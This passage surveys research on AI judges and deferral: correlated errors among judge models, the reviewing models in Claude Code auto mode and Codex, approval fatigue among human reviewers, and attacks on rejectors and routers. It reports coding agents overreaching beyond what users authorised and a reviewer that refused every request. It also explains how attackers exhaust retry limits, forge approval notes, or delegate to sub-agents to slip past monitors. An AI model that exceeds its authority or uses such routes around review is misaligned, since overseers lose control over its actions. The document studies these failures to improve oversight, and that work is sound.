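The judge also has to be capable enough to find the acting model's errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of three judges and could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's trouble checking its own work may have come from errors that were hard to spot rather than from judging itself.

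A separate judge can still make the same errors as the acting model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options would tempt any reader, but a judge that shares the acting model's error can still approve it, whatever the cause.

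More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has stated a connection between the models. An operator could buy two models from different vendors and still get almost no independence between their errors.

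Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to mark the answers of others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, so excluding the acting model from judging its own work isn't enough.

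Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit from mixing model families. They applied probes to 15 models' activations to read whether the models judged statements to be true or false. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families. With another type of probe, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using probes instead of asking the models reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate; the models' errors didn't become more independent.

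These results don't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues'. Gorbett and colleagues took their statements from existing datasets, so no model judged its own work. Using a different model as the judge avoids the acting model's preference for its own answers, which Lu and colleagues' experiments could detect. Once the judge is a different model, its accuracy probably matters more than which model family it belongs to.

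### Adding more judges

Several judges can share an error as easily as two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

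Adding more judges at the same correlation of 0.39 keeps the effective number of independent judges below 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The best single judge matched or outperformed the whole panel on all three datasets.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items in the main dataset. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than 0.1% of items. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and a system that defers only when its judges disagree would miss these errors. These rates may be high because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

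Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No vote or cascade that selects one of these models' answers can get those problems right. But a judge can reject an answer without knowing the correct one, so this limit doesn't apply to a system that defers to a human.

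### An experiment on cross-model review

Song also had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review Claude's work. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session. The difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 1.00), but a null result in 30 documents doesn't show that the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, scored 24.0%.

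Combining reviewers had a clearer effect. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude (adjusted p = 0.006). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair's 57% on the same documents (p = 0.184). The improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

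Even the significant result is uncertain for other reasons. Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against the raw output. The scoring program compared keywords with Korean text, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors itself, on instruction and in separate sessions. Because these errors didn't arise from gaps in Claude's knowledge, the experiment provides little evidence about whether another model would catch errors that do.

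### A different kind of evidence

A judge can also avoid repeating an error by checking something narrower than the original question. Lu and colleagues found that judging helped more on Sudoku, logic and mathematics problems than on factual questions. A judge can test a completed Sudoku grid row by row without knowing how to solve it, but checking a recalled fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

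Jin and colleagues tried to create a similar shortcut for medical images. Their procedure rechecks every answer that the model has accepted, using the same model in separate calls:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. From the two answers, it then writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to tell them apart. If the answers were "left lung" and "right lung", the question might ask which side the shadow is on.
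2. A new call sees only the image and this question, and records what the image shows.
3. Another call sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The system rejects the original answer if the model picks the other one.

The second answer doesn't count as a vote. It only helps decide what to look for.

In the main comparison, this procedure reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%. A breakdown by model, which should give the same averages, shows a smaller drop, from 71% to 45%. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The procedure takes about nine model calls per case, but a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers on a subset of cases where the procedure accepted 56%.

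A smaller experiment tested whether the content of the evidence matters. Models judged statements about whether a marked region was, for example, in the left or right half of an image. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra fact, 57% when given the region's horizontal position, which settles that question, and 44% when given its vertical position, which is true but irrelevant.

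The main results imply that the procedure also raises the share of right answers rejected from about 16% to 38%, and each of these rejections is a needless deferral. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the acting model is right. If it is right 41% of the time, as in Jin and colleagues' revision experiment, the procedure stops about 20 more errors per 100 answers and adds 9 needless deferrals. If the model were right 95% of the time and the judge's rates stayed the same, the procedure would stop fewer than 2 more errors and add about 21 needless deferrals. Counting the useful deferrals too, and assuming that the expert is always right, the change would then be justified only if an error were more than 13 times as bad as a deferral.

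## What a separate reviewing model catches in coding agents

Judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it, but a reviewer of a coding agent's actions has the narrower task of deciding whether the user permitted the next command and how much damage it could do. Claude Code's auto mode gives this task to a second model. Anthropic launched the mode as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made it Claude Code's default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August and extended it to most Claude apps in October.

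### From standing rules to a human

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, gives the order in which Claude Code handles a proposed action:

1. Standing rules apply first. Users and administrators can allow or forbid particular commands, or require a prompt for them. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that approves every Python command.
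2. Claude Code approves reading files and editing them in the working folder without a review, apart from a few protected locations.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter objects, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still objects, the action doesn't run. The refusal goes back to the agent, which has instructions to find a safer route and not to work around the block.
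6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Users can't change the limits of three and twenty. Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached a limit, but by September it refused the action and let the agent continue.

Most refusals therefore don't hand the decision to the user. The reviewer decides whether an action runs, and after a refusal the agent decides whether to try something else or ask the user. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Although a reviewer can stop a harmful command, it can't supply a detail that the agent should have asked about.

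### What the reviewer reads and which rules it applies

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Anthropic normally withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. When Anthropic tried including them, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. The reviewer caught the most overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

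Because the reviewer doesn't see the results, it can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job by its number found that number in a search or made it up. Claude Code now supplies a few of the missing facts itself. For instance, before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the reviewer.

The editable part of the reviewer's policy consists of four lists:

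| List | Effect |
|---|---|
| Environment | Names the repositories, domains and services that count as trusted |
| Hard deny | Blocks an action even if the user asks for it |
| Soft deny | Blocks an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically requested it |
| Allow | Makes exceptions to the soft-deny list |

According to Anthropic, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Developers can add to their organisation's lists but can't remove its entries. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer looks for these limits in the transcript at every check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A standing deny rule avoids this problem.

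### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

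The second stage greatly reduces interruptions at some loss of safety. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, the second stage prevents about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through about 0.1 more overreaching actions. That is a good trade unless one missed action is as bad as almost 800 needless blocks. After a needless block, the agent usually just has to try again.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed, and subtler overreach may be harder for the reviewer to catch too.

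In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement on running without checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

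### Compared with human approval

The case for making auto mode the default depends on how carefully people review commands. In a study Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the reviewing model's rate didn't change.

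The reviewer missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own work might look more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the reviewer's typical mistake in March was misjudging what the user had consented to. The study therefore provides little evidence about commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them.

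Figures from real use also suggest, though less conclusively, that people approve by habit. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, but most of those commands are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on the direction of the work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

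Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. It also leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, such harm would be more common in auto mode, at 0.72 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63.

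*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also supports the idea that reviewers become less attentive. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewers may have approved more agent code partly because they got better at judging which agents to trust, but the drop in comments suggests they also checked the code less carefully.

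*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents.

Asking about more actions can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows by simulating a reviewer who gets tired. Anthropic's figures roughly illustrate this. A user who has already answered 50 prompts catches about 5% of dangerous commands. If a filter instead showed the user only a few suspicious commands, including 83% of the dangerous ones, and the user caught 17% of those, the user would stop about 14% of all dangerous commands. That rate is still poor, which is why Anthropic lets the reviewing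 model block actions instead of only choosing which ones to show the user.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for approval. By default the request goes to the user, but with a setting called Auto-review it goes to a second Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle.

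OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the results of the agent's commands and the progress updates the agent writes for the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. Organisations and individual users can rewrite the reviewer's policy, and the organisation's version takes precedence.

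After the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without a review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so a human handled three requests instead of 720.

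OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in artificial test cases. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real incidents. OpenAI warns that its reviewer doesn't review harmful actions that the sandbox allows, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the argument about approval fatigue but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Two independent studies have tested the reviewers on requests that don't make clear what the agent may touch, and both found much higher miss rates.

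*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files on a shared system. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits in the project folder, which skip the reviewer. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

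In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. They didn't block out-of-scope and authorised actions at significantly different rates, so there was little sign that they could tell the two apart.

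For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. A user might ask for old files to be deleted, for instance, without saying that only their own files should go. Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
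|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures cover only 24 out-of-scope actions, and repeated checks of those same actions gave between 10 and 16 misses.

When the limits are unclear, the agent should usually ask the user, but the reviewers mostly let it proceed. It seems fair to fault a reviewer for this even though nobody stated a limit, because Anthropic designed its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. One of Anthropic's own examples of an action to block is an agent guessing which job a user meant by "cancel my job".

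A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Opus refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

Showing the reviewer the results of earlier commands helped only when it also knew the limits. When nine models took the same test, stating the limits cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results cut it further to 2%. This is evidence against hiding the results, but the test didn't include hostile text in them, and Anthropic hides them mainly to guard against such text. Anthropic has also found that some extra context helps its reviewer. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, Anthropic mainly gave it more information about the systems it protects, and its miss rate fell from 12%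 to 7%.

Codex's remaining errors were different from those Anthropic described in March, in which Anthropic's reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

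### Compared with the agent's own judgement

None of these tests gives the acting model and the reviewer the same approval decisions, so they can't show which decides better. In Yang and colleagues' last experiment, the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The reviewers had nothing to catch, and blocked between 0% and about 6% of authorised actions. The stated limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Even so, much of what looks like poor judgement in an agent may be missing information, and a reviewer that lacks the same information can't correct for that.

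In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with no reviewer. Claude Code overreached in none of its runs when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% without that text. Over the full benchmark, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which product it ran in, so the software around a model can affect overreach at least as much as the choice of model. Some of OpenHands's advantage may come from doing less of the task, because the overreach rate doesn't penalise unfinished work. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where agents that asked the user first exceeded their authority less often.

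The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with and without the products' safeguards. On average, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without safeguards and 0% with auto mode, while attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time without safeguards and 5.83% with Auto-review.

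Almost all of Claude's resistance came from the acting model, so the safeguards had very little left to stop. The safeguards cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, but it still did worse than Claude did without any. The improvement can't all be credited to the reviewing models, because Auto mode also scans incoming text for hostile instructions, and Auto-review works alongside a sandbox that was absent from the unprotected runs.

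The 0% result also applies only to those 72 scenarios. A security researcher later reported successful attacks on auto mode in small samples, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

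## How each design stands up to manipulation

An attacker can try to get a case that needs the expert past without review, or cause so many needless deferrals that the expert can't keep up. When an agent decides for itself whether to defer, one misleading text may be enough to avoid review. For example, a forged note saying that the user has already approved a deletion gives the agent a reason both to delete and not to ask. A separate rejector may still defer the case after the agent has been fooled. But the rejector is also a new target, because if an attacker misleads it alone, any case the agent would have got wrong anyway goes through without review.

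### How steady a model's confidence is

Advice from others can move a model's confidence much too far. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Because they had invented the advice, they could compare the change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule requires, compared with 1.10 times for supporting advice.

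A shift that large can carry a system's confidence past the range in which it would defer. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and a source that is right 80% of the time gives the other. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the first answer should fall 30 points, leaving each answer at 50%, so a system with a 75% threshold should defer. A shift 2.58 times as large leaves the first answer at 3% and the other at 97%, so the system acts on the other answer.

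The model switched answers more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 77%, even though the advice came from a source with 50% accuracy, which provides no information on a two-option question. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that models may accept claims they can't refute. If so, they are easiest to mislead where they know least, which is also where deferral matters most.

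In these tests, the model couldn't see its first answer. When it could, it changed its answer 39% of the time after contrary advice, instead of 85%, but its confidence also rose by about 0.21 without any new evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias. Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when presented as the user's, but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. This matters for agents because their context contains many of their own earlier decisions.

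The effect of misleading text also depends on how the system measures confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures on the same conversations. When a user's wrong suggestion made Qwen2.5-7B abandon a right answer, the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its current answer fell by 0.85 on average. A follow-up question would therefore have exposed the problem. When the user simply asked again, the score from a probe fitted to the model's first answers rose on 79 of 80 questions that the model kept getting wrong, although this pattern did not hold up on four of the other models. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved.

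*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that calibration deteriorates over several turns of persuasion. A confidence cutoff tuned on single questions may therefore be wrong by the tenth message. The paper's fix is a separate probe trained to correct the confidence at each turn.

Irrelevant text tends to cause extra deferrals. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models became steadily less certain as the researchers added up to ten distracting passages. Distractors that resembled the question more closely also reduced accuracy, so some of the extra deferrals would be justified. Still, anyone who can add text to the input can increase the expert's workload. *CaliDist* (2026) uses this weakness by adding distractions and using changes in the model's response to judge how far to trust it. This requires running the model several times per question.

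### Attacks on a trained rejector

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who make small changes to an input to influence a rejector that chooses between an already trained model and several experts. An untargeted attack tries to worsen the allocation in any way. A targeted attack steers cases to a chosen expert, perhaps because that expert is weak or the attacker has a share in a business that charges per case.

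On CIFAR-100, untargeted attacks reduced a standard system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. Attacks that steered images to the weakest of three simulated experts reduced it to 13.4%. If, as the analysis assumes, the attack doesn't affect the model's or the experts' answers, the whole loss comes from misrouting images.

Their defence, SARD, trains the rejector with a surrogate loss that takes such changes into account. For each possible decision-maker j (the model or one of the experts), it adds

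τ_j × [Φ_j(r(x)/ρ) + ν × max ‖Δ_j(x′) − Δ_j(x)‖]

The weight τ_j is the total cost of all the other choices, so it is largest for the best decision-maker. Φ_j is an ordinary surrogate loss that falls as j's score rises. Δ_j(x) lists the gaps between j's score and the others', and the maximum is taken over every altered input x′ within a set distance of x. A decision flips only when one of these gaps changes sign, so the last term penalises gaps that a small change to the input could shift a lot. The developer tunes ρ and ν to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness.

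The consistency guarantee has the form

excess loss under attack ≤ ε₀ + 0.69 × ε₁

where ε₀ is how far the acting model's error is from the best possible and ε₁ is how far the rejector's surrogate loss is from its minimum. The factor 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and applies to the logistic version of the loss. The bound takes this simple form when the minimisability gaps are zero. It also applies to a non-convex loss that is hard to minimise. SARD minimises a smooth loss that is never lower than that one, so even perfect training need not bring the bound to zero.

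*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems that learn to predict and defer together, where an attack can change the answer as well as the deferral. The paper's guarantee applies to a stricter loss than the one a real attack causes. If small changes could push an image to any of three wrong labels, this loss counts three errors, although a single attack can cause only one.

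Both defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The last column of the table shows the share of images that attackers would have to alter before the robust system made fewer errors overall:

| Test | Ordinary images, standard system | Ordinary images, robust system | Attacked images, standard system | Attacked images, robust system | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, rejector attacked | 72.8% | 67.0% | 17.2% | 49.8% | 15% |
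| CIFAR-10, whole system attacked | 82.7% | 75.6% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 22% |
| DermaMNIST (skin images), whole system attacked | 83.4% | 81.8% | 30.8% | 71.1% | 4% |

Few operators face attacks on 15% of their inputs, so the defence makes sense mainly where an error chosen by an attacker does far more harm than an ordinary one. The defence doesn't always raise the ordinary error this much. In a test on house prices, SARD kept it at 0.17 and almost eliminated the effect of the attacks.

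Training also takes much more computation. The one-stage method searches for a worst case separately for every possible outcome. With ten classes, three experts and ten search steps for each outcome, one pass through the data requires 131 times as much computation as usual.

These guarantees cover only changes within the chosen distance. Distance is a reasonable measure of slight alterations to an image, but a single added sentence can reverse the meaning of a document, so the results don't carry over easily to agents that read text.

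### Routers that read the user's text

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four routers, which choose between a weaker and a stronger language model. The attacker adds text to a query to change the router's choice. The routers were most vulnerable to attacks that made them send queries to the stronger model unnecessarily, and attacks on one router succeeded every time on nearly all benchmarks. The added text often resembled a difficult question, which routers learn to send to the stronger model.

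If an attacker triggers needless deferrals to a larger model, the main harm is a bigger bill. A human team, however, has a fixed amount of time. If reviewers read the 50 most doubtful cases each day, an attacker who submits 50 cases that look more doubtful than any genuine one would use up the whole day's review.

Attacks in the other direction keep hard questions away from the stronger model. On the school mathematics problems in this study, the stronger model scored 58% and the weaker one 14%, so the weaker model would get most of the diverted questions wrong. The weaker model may also have weaker safeguards, which would give users with harmful requests a reason to mislead the router.

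Zhang and colleagues trained a filter that detected over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries. But if one query in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% means about 25 false alarms for every attack caught.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends deciding from information the operator controls, such as the task type that the calling program declares, instead of letting user text relax the router's rules. This makes the router harder to manipulate, but it also discards much of the evidence about how hard a question is. The paper also warns about routers that learn from their own past decisions, since an attacker who submits enough queries could gradually bias the next version.

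### How much to show the judge

A reviewing model faces the same choice between information and exposure. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges to mark answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Qwen3-8B had answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% right. The rates below follow from their figures:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
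|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning persuaded the weaker judges, whereas DeepSeek and Claude used it to find errors but also rejected many more right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, however, every judge, weak or strong, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

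Average accuracy can hide this problem. On school mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were right, showing the Qwen3-8B judge the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

Part of the effect came from the reasoning's fluency. When Tu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Nobody had written the original reasoning to deceive a judge, so an agent trained to get past its reviewer might be even more persuasive.

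Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations and command results from Claude Code's reviewer makes sense because hostile text in a web page can hijack the agent, but the reviewer never reads that text. The drawback is that the reviewer also lacks the context described earlier.

A hijacked agent can still influence the reviewer even when the text is hidden, because the agent writes the commands that the reviewer judges. Anthropic therefore tells the reviewer to judge a command by what it would do, including through any script it runs, rather than by how it looks. A hijacked agent could also give a task to a second agent. Its instruction would take the place of the user's message, so the request would look authorised. Claude Code checks the task before handing it over and reviews the second agent's actions afterwards, but a problem found in the later review only produces a warning.

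Anthropic tuned the reviewer on overreach and honest mistakes because the company had real examples of both. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

### Fixed rules and limits on retries

Persuasive text can't override a fixed rule. If ordinary software enforces a ban on deleting a production database, misleading the agent and its reviewer doesn't lift the ban. A "hard deny" entry in the reviewer's policy is weaker, because a model still has to recognise that it applies. But fixed rules can't take intent into account. A broad ban stops work the user wants, and a narrow one may miss another command with the same effect. Anthropic says that its list of permissions to suspend in auto mode will inevitably be incomplete.

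Limits on retries address a different weakness, the chance that a dangerous action gets through on a repeated attempt. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in March, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% (1 − 0.83³) for three attempts and 98% for twenty. Similar attempts usually get similar verdicts, so the real chances are probably lower, but they still rise with each new variation. Claude Code's limits of three refusals in a row and twenty in a session cap this risk.

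Once Claude Code reaches a limit, safety depends on how carefully the user reads the approval prompts. An attacker who can provoke refusals can push Claude Code to that limit and bring back the stream of prompts that had worn users down.

### Acting models that resist attacks

If the acting model ignores hostile text, there is much less reason to add a separately trained policy. Anthropic's latest models nearly do this with known attacks, only 0.09% of which succeeded in the commissioned tests, even without safeguards. The studies of confidence used older or smaller models, and the confidence of newer ones may be steadier.

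New attacks can still succeed. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack in which every step looked reasonable by itself. It worked in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs with auto mode on, so the separate reviewer didn't reliably stop it either.

A model that resists hostile instructions does not necessarily know when to stop. In the AgentAbstain tests, which involved no attacker, 13 of the 17 models handled fewer than half of the task pairs correctly, and Liu and colleagues found that the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. A model can learn to distrust instructions on a web page, but an outdated record or a false figure contains no instructions, and the agent may have nothing else to check it against.

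## Who sets the threshold and who can change it

A developer can train a deferral threshold into a model, and an operator can set one in software when deploying the system. If neither does, the model still acts on some cases and escalates others, which amounts to applying a threshold that nobody chose. An operator can change a threshold set in software in seconds, but changing a trained one takes more training or a prompt that the model reliably follows.

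### The thresholds models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these unchosen thresholds in eight models, two from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowdworkers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with a statement of how reliable a simple rule was on similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In this first test, the prompt gave no information about how bad an error or an escalation would be.

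Every model escalated less as its accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's threshold. The last column below applies the cost formula in reverse, to show how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be to justify that threshold:

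| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Error cost that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |

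A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. No penalty for errors could justify that, because acting on a prediction that is certain to be right never incurs one.

Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. These figures are rough because they come from straight-line fits, and several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

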